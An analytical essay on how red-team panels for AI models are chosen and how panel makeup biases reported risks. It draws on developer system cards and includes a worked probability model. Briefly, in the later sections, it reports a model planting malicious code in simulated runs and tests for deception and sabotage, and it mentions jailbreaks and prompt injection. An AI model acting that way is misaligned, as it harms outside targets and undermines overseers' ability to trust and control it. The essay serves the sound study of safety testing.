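# How Red-Team Panels for AI Systems Are Chosen, and How the Choice Affects the Risks They Report

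## What a red-team panel is and where bias can enter

Red teaming is structured testing in which people or programs act as attackers to find flaws in a system before a real attacker does or a user stumbles on them. With a chatbot, testers try to elicit responses the developer does not want, such as instructions for a weapon, a slur, private details about a named person, or a falsehood stated with confidence. They record each request and the response. The people a developer gathers for one such exercise are its panel. Whoever selects the panel may choose specialists, contractors, crowdworkers (people who take small paid tasks online) or members of the public.

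The choice of members matters because a chatbot accepts any text, and even a large panel can try only a tiny part of what users will eventually ask. Which part it tries depends on what its members think of, know how to do and find alarming. Suppose a company about to sell a chatbot in English and Swahili asks twelve security researchers to attack it, and none of them speaks Swahili. Even if they do excellent work, their findings will contain almost nothing about how the chatbot behaves in Swahili, and a manager who sees a short list of problems could easily conclude that it has few.

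Perceived risk means the risks a panel reports and the severity it assigns them. It is different from the harm the system would actually cause, which nobody can observe before release. Selection bias is a systematic tilt in the findings that comes from who sat on the panel rather than from the system. An example would be the twelve researchers reporting no Swahili problems because they never tried Swahili. The same report would be evidence about the chatbot if it came from competent Swahili speakers who had tried hard to find problems.

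### From war games to chatbots

Red-teaming began in the military, but accounts differ on why the team is called red. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in the early nineteenth century, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the colour to the Soviet Union, whose side some American officers played in Cold War exercises. It also repeats the suggestion that the idea goes back to the Devil's Advocate, whom the Catholic Church appointed from the thirteenth century to argue against candidates for sainthood.

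Military reviewers were concerned about who sat on red teams long before anyone red-teamed a chatbot. In *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), the Defense Science Board, a group of outside advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, called for "unusually careful selection of staff" and listed expertise, professional or cultural perspective, imagination and a critical bent as grounds for choosing someone. It warned that a team meant to play an adversary can instead produce "mirror images" of its own side. Its examples include the Japanese war games before Pearl Harbor, whose players, by the Board's account, assumed that battleships would decide the war and did not consider how aircraft carriers would affect it. The Board wrote with hindsight and did not show that other players would have foreseen more.

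The same review describes a US Navy programme in which members' outlook probably mattered less. Since the early 1970s, it had looked for ways an enemy might find and threaten American missile submarines, judging threats by physics and operational feasibility rather than cultural differences. The programme still needed very capable people, but their values did not affect whether a sensor could detect a submarine.

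Computer security resembles the submarine case. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency started using red teams in the 1980s to test classified systems. NIST, the American standards institute, defines a *red team* in its glossary as a group authorised to imitate "a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities". Success is usually easy to judge, because the attacker either got into the network or did not. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early report on the abuse of AI, recommended red teaming for AI as well, and described the usual team as security experts, members of the organisation under attack, or both.

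Testers of language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it) still look for security holes, but they also try to provoke outputs that are hateful, biased or wrong. An American executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, defined AI red teaming to include the search for "harmful or discriminatory outputs". Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, objected that the order leaves open who besides the developers should take part. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines red teaming as a structured process for finding "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats", and *STAR* (2024), a paper on red-teaming method, adopts this definition. Both definitions require someone to judge which outputs are harmful, which is less clear-cut than whether a password was stolen. Gillespie and colleagues point out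 that AI companies rarely discuss how they make that decision or whether their teams are the right people to make it.

### What the panel hands over

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the records OpenAI asks its outside testers to produce. A typical record contains the prompt and output (or the whole conversation), a category, a risk level such as low, medium or high, and notes on how the tester arrived at that level. For example, one of the twelve researchers might submit an exchange in which the chatbot revealed its hidden instructions, file it under security, mark it "high" and explain why an attacker would want those instructions.

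Company staff then check whether an existing policy rule covers each recorded example and, if so, whether the output broke it. If no rule applies, they decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers and the company may disagree about what counts as acceptable.

The records are also used after the exercise ends. OpenAI uses testers' prompts as seeds for automated tests, which it can rerun cheaply on later models. For its image generator DALL-E 3, it had a language model write more prompts based on the testers' prompts. During work on GPT-4, testers noticed that the model could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, and OpenAI then built further tests of that ability. This is a sensible use of expensive human work, but it can also carry omissions into later tests. If nobody on the panel wrote a Swahili prompt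 to use as a seed, the automated tests may also leave out Swahili for years unless someone notices.

### OpenAI's admission about the GPT-4 panel

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its testing, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, from March 2023, probably contains the clearest admission by any developer that the choice of testers biases the results.

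OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and engaged more than 50. It looked for expertise mainly in:

- fairness, disinformation, and industry trust and safety (the work of policing abuse on online services);
- alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend;
- chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk and cybersecurity;
- economics, law, education, healthcare and human-computer interaction.

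That list is broader than the account by Gillespie and colleagues, who describe the group as coming primarily from trust and safety and cybersecurity. Panel members had to have prior research or experience in the risk areas. OpenAI conceded that the panel therefore leaned towards "groups with specific educational and professional backgrounds", meaning people with a lot of higher education or industry experience. Members also typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries such as the US, Canada and the UK.

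OpenAI said its choice of red teamers "likely influenced both how red teamers interpreted particular risks" and how they probed the model's politics, values and default behaviour. It said its way of finding researchers also likely favoured the risks "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms".

OpenAI knew whom it had invited, so its description of the panel is good evidence of who was on it. Its statement about how the panel's makeup affected the findings deserves less trust, because it was OpenAI's own judgement, hedged with "likely" and not backed by a measurement. OpenAI did not compare the findings with those of a differently chosen group, or break them down by the testers' backgrounds. A company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own safety testing, which makes the admission more credible. But the admission doesn't show how large the effect was or which risks the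 panel missed.

OpenAI also had a decent reason for the criterion, because it wanted to test areas where a layperson cannot tell a dangerous answer from a useless one. Someone who knows no chemistry cannot judge whether a recipe for a toxin would work. A panel of chemists is right for that question, and its findings mislead only if people read them as covering everything that could go wrong. OpenAI warned that the exercise was not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks. In a footnote, it also extended "expert" to include lived experience, the knowledge a person has from belonging to a group or place. Its later panels were broader, and the *GPT-4o System Card* reports more than 100 outside testers who spoke 45 languages between them.

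### Five steps at which selection can act

A red-teaming exercise has five steps: choosing the risk areas, recruiting the panel, probing the system, judging severity and reporting the findings. The choice of panelists can bias the outcome at each step in different ways.

Someone has to choose the risk areas before outside testers join. Ahmad and colleagues say that internal teams generally make the first decisions, because they know the early test results and what the new model is likely to do. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to areas that included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act on its own. For DALL-E 3, it gave more priority to misleading images and biased depictions. In the Swahili example, the company's security staff draw up the plan. They list data leaks, malware and hidden instructions, but not medical advice in Swahili, because none of them has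 had a reason to think of it. Outside testers can add to the plan later if the company has invited someone who would want to.

Recruiting follows from the plan. The company asks for a record of security research, approaches people its staff already know, and ends up with twelve researchers who work in English, without ever turning away a Swahili speaker. The GPT-4 criterion has a more general problem, because testers can only have prior research or experience in a risk area if somebody has already recognised it as a risk. If no field has studied a danger yet, there are no experts to invite. Counting lived experience as expertise would help somewhat, provided that recruiters look for people who have it.

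During probing, members fall back on what they know, especially when time is short. Feffer and colleagues studied six published exercises and found that some testers with limited time kept attacking the same risk area because harmful outputs came easily there. The twelve researchers would probably try English tricks that had worked on other chatbots, and a few might paste in machine-translated Swahili. They would struggle to notice the kind of problem that Roya Pakzad, a technology and human rights researcher, found when she tested GPT-4 in English and Farsi. The Financial Times (2023) reported that she found a higher proportion of made-up names in the Farsi answers. This is one tester's result on one model, but a tester who knew only English could not have produced it.

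Bias can also enter when researchers judge how severe a flaw is. Suppose that the reply to a machine-translated prompt uses a word that looks harmless in English translation but that a Swahili speaker would take as an ethnic insult, and the researcher marks it "low" or does not record it. People can judge the same evidence very differently. The Defense Science Board describes a committee on missile threats, chaired by Donald Rumsfeld in 1998, that examined the same data as the intelligence agencies and came to different conclusions. Gillespie and colleagues note, as a closer parallel, that social media companies that began by using their own employees to judge content often underestimated the harm to women, marginalised racial and ethnic groups and sexual minorities. Their essay argues by analogy and reports no new study of red teams, so it gives a reason to expect the same mistake there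 but does not measure how common it is. Bias can also make ratings too high, since a specialist may rate a flaw in her own field as more serious than anyone else would.

Reporting is the last stage at which bias can enter. For example, a researcher may note that the chatbot seemed odd in Swahili, but the form has no category for this and the summary for management leaves it out. Outsiders see even less, since developers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only half of the exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) is a proposal for a workshop whose organisers include staff of OpenAI and Microsoft. It notes that non-disclosure agreements often hide red teaming, and that researchers had barely begun to study how testers are selected and what blind spots they have.

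### Three claims that need separate evidence

The statement that selection biases red teaming bundles together three claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

1. Selection changes what testers attempt. To check this, a researcher would give differently chosen panels the same system, instructions and hours, and compare the prompts. In the Swahili example the difference is close to certain. Adding more testers of the same kind would hardly help, because each has almost no chance of trying the language.
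2. Selection changes what succeeds. Here the panels need the same goal, and the researcher counts how often each of them reaches it. The advantage could go either way. A Swahili speaker might slip past the safeguards with slang that no translation program would produce, while a security researcher might know technical tricks that the Swahili speaker has never heard of.
3. Selection changes what people judge harmful. The cleanest test shows identical outputs to different annotators, the people who decide whether an output is harmful and who are often not the ones who elicited it.

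Published exercises seldom separate the effect of a panel's members from the effect of their working conditions. Feffer and colleagues concluded that team selection and resources can bias which risks an exercise investigates. In their cases, crowds worked under time limits and with ordinary access to the models, whereas experts had fewer limits and sometimes got models without safeguards. When two such panels report different risks, the difference may come from the members or the conditions.

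If two panels reported different risks, the difference would not show which panel was closer to the truth. Both could be wrong about the harm the system goes on to cause, and finding out requires evidence from outside the panels, such as incidents after release.

The remedy depends on which of the claims hold. If panels differ only in what they judge harmful, a developer can keep its attackers and show their transcripts to a wider set of annotators. That won't be enough if panels differ in what they attempt, because annotators can't judge a conversation that never took place, such as one in Swahili.

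## How developers assemble their panels

Whether anyone tests a chatbot in Swahili depends on whom the developer asks, and most of the evidence about whom developers ask comes from their own documents, such as OpenAI's account of its GPT-4 panel. These documents are good evidence of whom a company engaged and what criteria it announced. But a description of the participants doesn't show whom the staff considered but didn't choose, or who declined after reading the terms. A headcount also doesn't show how the testers divided the work, since ten members of a panel of 100 may have written most of the prompts.

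### Priorities first, then people

The white paper that Ahmad and colleagues wrote for OpenAI in November 2024 is probably the fullest description of the process. It describes four steps: OpenAI chooses testers to suit the goals of the exercise, decides which version of the model they will see, gives them an interface and instructions, and turns their findings into repeatable tests. To choose testers, OpenAI needs a list of priority areas, which its own staff usually draw up.

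Staff draw up the list through threat modelling, which means working out in advance who might use the system to harm whom, and how. They can draw on early test results, past problems with the company's content rules and how they expect people to use the product. Ideally, each area gets a guiding question. For the natural sciences, Ahmad and colleagues ask whether the model changes the risks by making work faster, cheaper or possible with less expertise. For medicine and law, they ask whether it is overconfident or invents citations, and for bias, they ask about decisions on hiring, education and credit.

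Each question largely determines who should answer it, since the first needs a scientist and the second needs a doctor or a lawyer. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), a short summary of the white paper, states that the priorities guide how the panel is formed and that outside testers can add to them only afterwards.

Ahmad and colleagues say that the ideal panel may vary by professional background, education level, gender, age, geographic location and languages spoken. These are examples, which may be why the list omits religion, disability and political outlook, though each could affect what a person finds offensive. They also set no targets, so the paper doesn't help a developer choose between adding a tenth chemist and a first Swahili speaker.

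Developers next decide which version of the model to give the testers. It may be an early model with no safeguards, a later one that has learned to refuse some requests, a nearly finished one with filters around it, or the product that the public already uses. Testing an early model shows what the system can do, but a flaw found in it may be gone by release. Testing the public product gives the most realistic picture, but users are already exposed to any flaws the testers find.

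The interface also affects what testers can find. OpenAI has given some testers direct access through code, which lets them run many prompts automatically, and others the ordinary chat window or a special platform that shows several answers side by side. A historian who can't program will get little out of access through code, however well OpenAI chose her. Instructions can also limit what testers contribute. For exploratory work, OpenAI often leaves testers free to try what they like, and their backgrounds then influence the findings most. In more structured exercises, it names the areas and threats beforehand. A varied panel with narrow instructions could produce much the same report as a narrow panel, and readers could not tell why from the list of members alone.

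### The limitations OpenAI lists

Ahmad and colleagues end with six limitations of red teaming:

- findings go out of date as models change;
- the work costs a lot of time and money;
- testers may suffer from reading harmful material and thinking like attackers, especially if they belong to marginalised groups;
- a newly found attack can help criminals if it leaks;
- testers get early access to a model, which may give them an unfair advantage in research or business;
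- as models improve, people need to know more to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

OpenAI had said in 2023 that its choice of testers probably influenced the findings on GPT-4, but selection bias is not among the six items on the white paper's list. The summary that OpenAI published with the white paper also omits selection bias, and keeps only three of the six items (findings going out of date, leaks and the growing need for knowledge).

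Ahmad and colleagues still treat the makeup of the panel as one of the main design decisions, and write that AI systems need testing by people with "diverse perspectives and worldviews". They may have left it out of the limitations because they regard it as something a developer can get right. The omission matters in practice because they propose remedies for several of the limitations they do list, such as strict control of information to prevent leaks and mental health support for testers, but no check on whether a different panel would have found something else.

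Some of the six could make selection bias worse. If judging an answer takes ever more knowledge, developers will look for people with longer training, and there are fewer of them. If the work is hardest on members of marginalised groups, some of them will turn it down, and the panel will lose people who could recognise insults that others miss. Ahmad and colleagues do not draw either conclusion, and neither effect has been measured.

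### Ways onto a panel

The simplest way to recruit is for staff to invite people whose work they know. This is quick and lets the company judge a person's competence and discretion before showing them an unreleased model, but it limits the panel to people the staff have heard of.

An open call reaches further. In 2023, OpenAI invited applications for its Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of experts whom it could call on for different projects. It named 26 fields, from chemistry and cybersecurity to anthropology, child safety and linguistics, and said it would give priority to variety in both geography and field. Its criteria included:

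- demonstrated expertise or experience in a relevant field;
- a passion for improving AI safety;
- no conflicts of interest;
- a diverse or traditionally underrepresented background;
- fluency in more than one language.

Applicants did not need technical skill or experience with AI. They could commit as little as five hours a year, so people with full-time jobs could join. OpenAI offered payment under terms that usually included confidentiality. Applications closed on 1 December 2023.

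This was a serious attempt to recruit outside the company's usual circle, and the criteria are much broader than the prior research or experience that OpenAI had required for GPT-4. They still act as a filter. Asking for a passion for AI safety, for example, favours people who already worry about AI, whose concerns may differ from those of a nurse or a shopkeeper who has never thought about it. Joining the network did not guarantee any testing work, because OpenAI said it would pick members for each project according to fit, although it also promised to emphasise new perspectives in later rounds. The published criteria mainly describe the first of these two selections. A call for applications also contains no record of who applied, whom OpenAI accepted or how often it used them.

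A developer can instead hire a firm that specialises in red teaming. ITPro reported that OpenAI planned to hire such firms as part of an effort to prevent its models from being used in cyberattacks. The hired firm chooses the people who write the prompts, so even the developer may know little about their backgrounds.

Crowdwork platforms and public events let in many more people, who largely select themselves. Anthropic had crowdworkers attack an early version of Claude, its chatbot, and released a dataset of 38,961 of their attacks. At DEF CON, a hacker conference, attendees attacked models from several companies. Ahmad and colleagues also mention public contests with prizes. None of these groups is a cross-section of the public, since DEF CON attracts hackers and contests attract people who think they can win.

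Government institutes are the other main source of testers. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) employs its own researchers and can design its own tests, so the developer has less say over who tests the model and what they look for. The developer still controls which version of an unreleased model the institute receives and when.

### Three kinds of team in six exercises

Feffer and colleagues identified three kinds of team in the six exercises they studied and described how each kind, and the resources it received, may have biased the results.

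| Team | Exercises | Typical conditions | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handpicked specialists from inside or outside the company | OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Microsoft's Bing Chat | Few limits on time or computing; sometimes a model without safeguards | Greater depth on the risks that academics and AI firms give priority |
| Crowdworkers or people at a live event | Anthropic's Claude 1, the DEF CON event | Limited time; ordinary access | Concentration on risks where attacks succeed easily, with harder ones perhaps left untested |
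| Language models that attack another model or themselves | DeepMind's Gopher | Usually full access to the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training | Restriction to the kinds of offensive reply that appear in existing datasets |

The bias of the third kind of team also comes from people. An automated exercise needs a program to detect offensive replies, and that program is trained on examples people collected earlier. Feffer and colleagues name one such dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, and point out that these datasets cover only certain kinds of offence.

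The classification is useful, but it is based on only six exercises, and only one of them used language models as attackers. Feffer and colleagues found their cases by searching public reports and news stories, so they could not include exercises that companies kept private. They acknowledge that their selection does not represent the full range of practice.

Anthropic used different recruits for different purposes in its two exercises. For Claude 1 it paid crowdworkers to look for harmful behaviour in general, and for Claude 2 it brought in specialists to investigate national security risks. Comparing those teams by the number of problems they found would make little sense.

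### From GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra

GPT-4o, which could listen and speak as well as read and write, had one of the broadest panels of individual experts that OpenAI has described. According to OpenAI, its more than 100 outside testers, with 45 languages between them, had backgrounds in 29 countries. They worked in four phases between March and June 2024:

1. Ten testers tried early versions that took in sound and text, with one request and one reply at a time.
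2. Thirty testers tried versions with early safeguards, which also accepted images and allowed longer conversations.
3. Sixty-five testers tried versions with improved safeguards.
4. Sixty-five testers tried near-final versions through the iPhone app, as a customer would.

The phases had 170 places in total, so some people probably took part in more than one. Only ten outsiders saw the earliest versions, so anything they didn't try had to wait for a later phase.

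The figures for countries and languages are limited evidence of how broad the testing was. Readers can't tell whether 45 languages means dozens of bilingual testers or a few who each speak many languages, and a tester who speaks Swahili may have tested only in English. The testers' self-reported fields are the same 26 that OpenAI had named in its open call the year before. This would be expected if OpenAI drew the panel from its network, or if testers chose from a form listing those fields, and in either case the list reflects what OpenAI thought to ask for.

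The panel's breadth had at least one visible effect. Ahmad and colleagues report that the variety of voices and accents in the testers' recordings helped OpenAI build tests of how well GPT-4o served different speakers. A panel drawn only from California would have supplied less varied recordings. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a narrower panel, so it is unclear how much the panel's breadth changed the overall list of risks.

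The number of testers then grew. The GPT-5 system card from August 2025, as quoted by CyberScoop, reports more than 9,000 hours of work by over 400 external testers and experts. That averages about 22 hours each, though individual hours may have varied widely. Testing priorities included violent attack planning, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), bioweapons, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. GPT-4o's testers had also covered bias, misinformation, copyright and multilingual behaviour. The quoted GPT-5 list shows what OpenAI emphasised, but it is not exhaustive, so OpenAI may still have tested those areas.

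The emphasis is similar in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports "targeted red-teaming for advanced cybersecurity and biology capabilities". OpenAI also collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, but that feedback concerned real uses of the product rather than attempts to attack it. The card lists external red-teaming campaigns on cybersecurity separately from UK AISI's tests of the safeguards.

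By September, the outside testers whom OpenAI described at most length were organisations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names five of them:

- Gray Swan, which makes red-teaming tools, tested prompt injection with 1,810 attacks selected from contests it had run earlier in the year.
- UK AISI tested whether the model would attack outside targets during a simulated cybersecurity exercise, and whether it would sabotage safety research.
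- Apollo Research tested for strategic deception and sabotage.
- SecureBio, a non-profit that works on catastrophic biological risks, tested biological knowledge and skills.
- Irregular, a security company, tested the ability to find and exploit software flaws.

Their subjects are cybersecurity, biology and loss of control (the danger that an AI system acts against the wishes of those responsible for it). All five gave OpenAI detailed results. UK AISI, for instance, found that the model took harmful actions such as planting malicious code in 60 of 499 simulated runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A general panel would have been unlikely to build that test. But UK AISI based it on attacks that other models had recently carried out, so it examined a known danger. The institute also warned that it had tested only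 a narrow range of undesired behaviours.

Specialist organisations also work under constraints. Apollo Research had three days to test a model, and it had fast access to a version with readable reasoning on only two of them. The model often showed signs of suspecting that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

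Two groups of specialists also reached different results on the same model. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning software with all its defences switched on. OpenAI's own security experts supervised a run in which the model spent 29 hours on a less protected version of a widely used browser, then broke into the official release after another 12 hours. The groups had different targets and working conditions, and perhaps different definitions of "hardened", so the results do not show that either group was biased. However, a reader who saw only one group's results would have come away with a different impression of the danger than one who saw both.

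Individual experts still take part, but many of those in the Astra card helped decide what to test and how to judge the results instead of attacking the model. Fourteen outside experts answered a survey that helped OpenAI set provisional danger thresholds for new biology tests. At a two-day workshop, 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders helped it decide which biological threats to worry about and how to measure them. Other scientists wrote test questions based on laboratory procedures they had used. These experts may have more influence than an ordinary tester because a threshold affects how OpenAI interprets every later score. On one test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, the provisional threshold was 0.60 and the model scored 0.40. Fourteen different experts might have led OpenAI to choose a stricter or looser threshold.

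Much of what OpenAI now reports about outside testing concerns named organisations and severe technical dangers, but its documents don't show that specialist organisations have replaced broad panels. The reported number of outside testers rose from more than 50 for GPT-4 to over 400 for GPT-5, and the Astra card still refers to human red teaming and external jailbreak testing. Some of the shift towards named organisations may be in reporting, since a named organisation's numerical result is easier to describe than 400 people's conversations.

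### How few organisations do the testing

There are signs that Anthropic, Google and Meta rely on some of the same specialists as OpenAI. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares how developers document their chemical and biological tests. It reports that variants of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test appear in different developers' reports, including Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. This suggests that developers use the same test, but not necessarily the same testers, because a developer's own staff can run SecureBio's questions.

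Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is the company's own account of its work on OpenAI's model. CNN, in August 2026, and The Indian Express, in September 2026, mentioned Irregular in connection with tests for Meta and Google. If those reports are right, at least three developers have used Irregular for cybersecurity testing. Press mentions are weaker evidence than system cards, though, and these do not establish how much of Meta's or Google's testing Irregular did.

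Red-team work could plausibly concentrate in a few firms even if nobody intended to keep others out. Few people can find a new flaw in a modern browser or judge a plan for altering a virus, and a developer with a release date will prefer a firm that already has the tests, the secure computers and a record of keeping secrets. Each contract adds to that record and makes the next one easier to win, so newcomers would find it hard to catch up.

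Sharing testers lets the same people put the same questions to several models and compare the answers. The 2025 comparison suggests that developers sometimes lose this advantage by reporting on the same test in different ways. Sharing can also spread mistakes. If a virology test leaves out one route to a dangerous experiment, every developer that relies on it will miss that route, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation. If four developers used four unrelated panels, at least one panel would be more likely to notice the omission.

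A specialist test shared by several developers is much less worrying when each developer also uses its own experts and a varied outside panel. The evidence shows some overlap among developers' testers, but it doesn't show that a few firms have taken over testing for all the major developers.

### The case for choosing experts

The best argument for choosing testers by expertise is the one behind the GPT-4 panel, that a layperson may not recognise a dangerous answer. A test in the Astra card, in which models look for mistakes in laboratory procedures, suggests how hard this can be. Scientists with doctorates in relevant fields wrote down procedures they had used and invented three realistic errors for each. When OpenAI gave the 156 questions to 12 other experts with doctorates, the 80th-percentile score was 36.4%. The model scored 48.4%. If most trained biologists get most of the answers wrong,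 a member of the public is very unlikely to be able to tell whether the model has given good advice.

Experts can also recognise when a danger is smaller than it seems. SecureBio tested whether the model could plan a way around biosecurity screening, and one answer was the first it had seen to get full marks on both criteria. Its expert reviewers then found possible problems with the plan's efficiency and reliability, and were uncertain whether it would work in practice. A panel without that expertise would have had only the alarming score. A false alarm may lead a developer to block legitimate research or spend time on the wrong safeguard.

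Another reason is secrecy. Irregular's tests found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, including one that let a stranger read and change data in a widely used system. Until the makers fix such flaws, anyone who knows about them could exploit or sell them. OpenAI withheld the names of the products its own experts had broken into and showed its detailed biological attack scenarios only to selected outside parties. SecureBio received a version of the model without the usual refusals on biology, because refusals can hide the extent of a model's knowledge. A responsible company would not give that version to an anonymous crowd, and testers who never see it may underestimate the danger.

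Places on a panel are also limited, so developers have to choose who gets them. It is reasonable to spend more on looking for a flaw that could contribute to an epidemic than for one that would produce an offensive joke. Crowds that stick to easy attacks, as in the cases Feffer and colleagues describe, are unlikely to find failures that are rare and difficult to trigger.

These are strong reasons for having virologists run the virology test, but not for filling the rest of the panel with virologists or letting them decide how much of the budget virology should get. The argument from secrecy is also easy to apply too broadly. A company needs people it can trust, but its staff may end up choosing from the much smaller group of people they already know. A Swahili-speaking nurse can sign the same confidentiality agreement as a professor, and most of what she would test is not secret.

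A developer can choose by expertise and still have a varied panel if it defines expertise broadly. Ahmad and colleagues, for example, include knowledge of regional politics and culture alongside law and medicine. But developers may bring in the right specialists late. In October 2025, two months after GPT-5 came out, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) announced that more than 170 mental health experts had helped the company improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. By OpenAI's account, the update reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80%. OpenAI did not describe these experts as red teamers, and it already knew of the danger, having said at launch that it was working on better measures of distress. Still, there was a great deal for these experts to improve even after more than 400 external testers had worked on GPT-5.

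## How selection could bias findings: the argument and a worked model

Basic probability theory shows how the choice of testers could affect what a panel finds, and what a developer would have to measure to know the size of the effect.

### The chance that a panel finds a flaw

Suppose that tester i has a probability p(i,r) of finding risk r during an exercise, and so misses it with probability 1 − p(i,r). If the testers work independently, so that one person's luck has no bearing on another's, the chance that they all miss the risk is the product of their individual chances of missing it. The panel's chance of finding it is therefore

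1 − Π(1 − p(i,r)),

where Π means multiplying over all the testers.

The following numbers are invented. Eight security researchers, a lawyer and a doctor test the English and Swahili chatbot. None of the ten speaks Swahili. The chatbot has one security flaw and one flaw that appears only in Swahili. A specialist finds a flaw in her own field with probability 0.3, and anyone else finds it with probability 0.02.

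All ten miss the security flaw with probability 0.7⁸ × 0.98², or about 0.06, so the panel finds it with probability 0.94. They all miss the Swahili flaw with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82, so they find it with probability 0.18. The company could change the panel in two ways:

| Panel | Finds the security flaw | Finds the Swahili flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Original ten | 0.94 | 0.18 |
| Ten, with two Swahili speakers in place of two security researchers | 0.89 | 0.58 |
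| Twenty, chosen like the original ten | 0.997 | 0.33 |

Replacing two people raises the chance of finding the Swahili flaw far more than hiring ten more people like those already on the panel. An extra tester helps only when everyone else has missed the flaw. Since the original panel rarely misses the security flaw, one more security researcher would raise the chance of finding it by less than 2 percentage points. A first Swahili speaker would raise the chance of finding the Swahili flaw by about 25 points, as much as 18 additional non-speakers would.

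The replacement also lowers the chance of finding the security flaw by 5 percentage points, while raising the chance of finding the other flaw by 40. It is worthwhile unless the security flaw would do more than about seven and a half times as much harm as the other. That could easily be true if the security flaw exposes every customer's records and the other produces a rude word, so the developer still has to judge how harmful each flaw would be.

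### Where the argument needs data

We can establish part of the argument without an experiment. If the people on a panel are less likely to find a certain flaw than the people left off it, then, all else equal, the panel will find that flaw less often than it could have. How much less depends on the difference between a specialist's chance of finding the flaw and everyone else's, which is very large in the example. The next table keeps a Swahili speaker's chance of finding the Swahili flaw at 0.3 and varies a non-speaker's chance.

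| Non-speaker's chance | Original ten | Ten, including two speakers | Twenty, no speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Once a non-speaker's chance of finding the flaw rises above about 0.06, doubling the panel works better than bringing in two speakers, though it requires ten more people. At a chance of 0.20, the choice of testers hardly matters. Machine translation could plausibly raise non-speakers' chances if the flaw is, say, a recipe for poison that the chatbot refuses to give in English but provides in Swahili. It would help much less with an insult that looks harmless in translation. A developer can find out how much it helps only by having both speakers and non-speakers look for the same flaws.

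The formula also assumes that anyone who triggers a flaw recognises and reports it, and that each flaw takes only one kind of skill to find. Suppose a tester must use a technical trick to get past the safeguards and then understand the Swahili reply. Security researchers and Swahili speakers working separately might never find that flaw, but a pair working together could, so the findings depend on how panel members work as well as on who they are.

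### Shared blind spots

Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions. People who took the same courses, read the same papers and use the same tools tend to miss the same things.

Suppose all the non-speakers use the same translation program, which has a 0.1 chance of producing the phrase that triggers the Swahili flaw. If it does, each tester has a 0.2 chance of finding the flaw. Otherwise none can find it. Each tester's overall chance is still 0.02, but ten testers together now find the flaw with probability 0.09 instead of 0.18. Twenty find it with probability 0.10 instead of 0.33, and even a thousand could not do better than 0.10, because the program has only a 0.1 chance of producing the phrase.

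The same thing can happen in the field that the panel seems to cover best. There may be an even chance that the security flaw is of a kind the eight researchers learned to look for. If each finds that kind with probability 0.6 and never finds any other, each still has an overall chance of 0.3, but the panel's chance drops from 0.94 to about 0.50. In general, for the same average individual chance of success, a panel finds less when its members' chances rise and fall together. The size of a panel whose members are similar is therefore a poor guide to its coverage (the share of possible failures that it explores).

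Dependence between testers can also help. Testers who divide up the work or build on each other's discoveries may find more than they would separately, so a developer can reduce some of the harm by coordinating them. But dividing up the work won't help them find a flaw that none of them can detect.

### What usability testing found

Software designers faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when they wanted to know how many people they needed to find the places where an interface confuses its users. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted data from 11 studies to the formula

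Found(i) = N(1 − (1 − λ)ⁱ),

where i is the number of people, N is the total number of problems and λ is the chance that one average person reveals the average problem. This is the panel formula with identical testers, added up over N problems. It fitted most of the studies very well.

The average value of λ was 0.31, which means five people would find about 84% of the problems. Many practitioners concluded that five users are enough. But for a large office package λ was only 0.12, so five people would find 47%. Fifteen users found 145 problems in that package, and 76 of these were each found by only one user, which suggests that many more remained.

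Nielsen (2000) favored small tests but recommended more than five people for a product with distinct groups of users. He suggested three or four from each group if there are two groups, and three from each if there are more. He thought each group needed fewer than five because observations from different groups overlap. That reasoning fails for a flaw that only one group can encounter, so a red team that used his numbers might include too few Swahili speakers.

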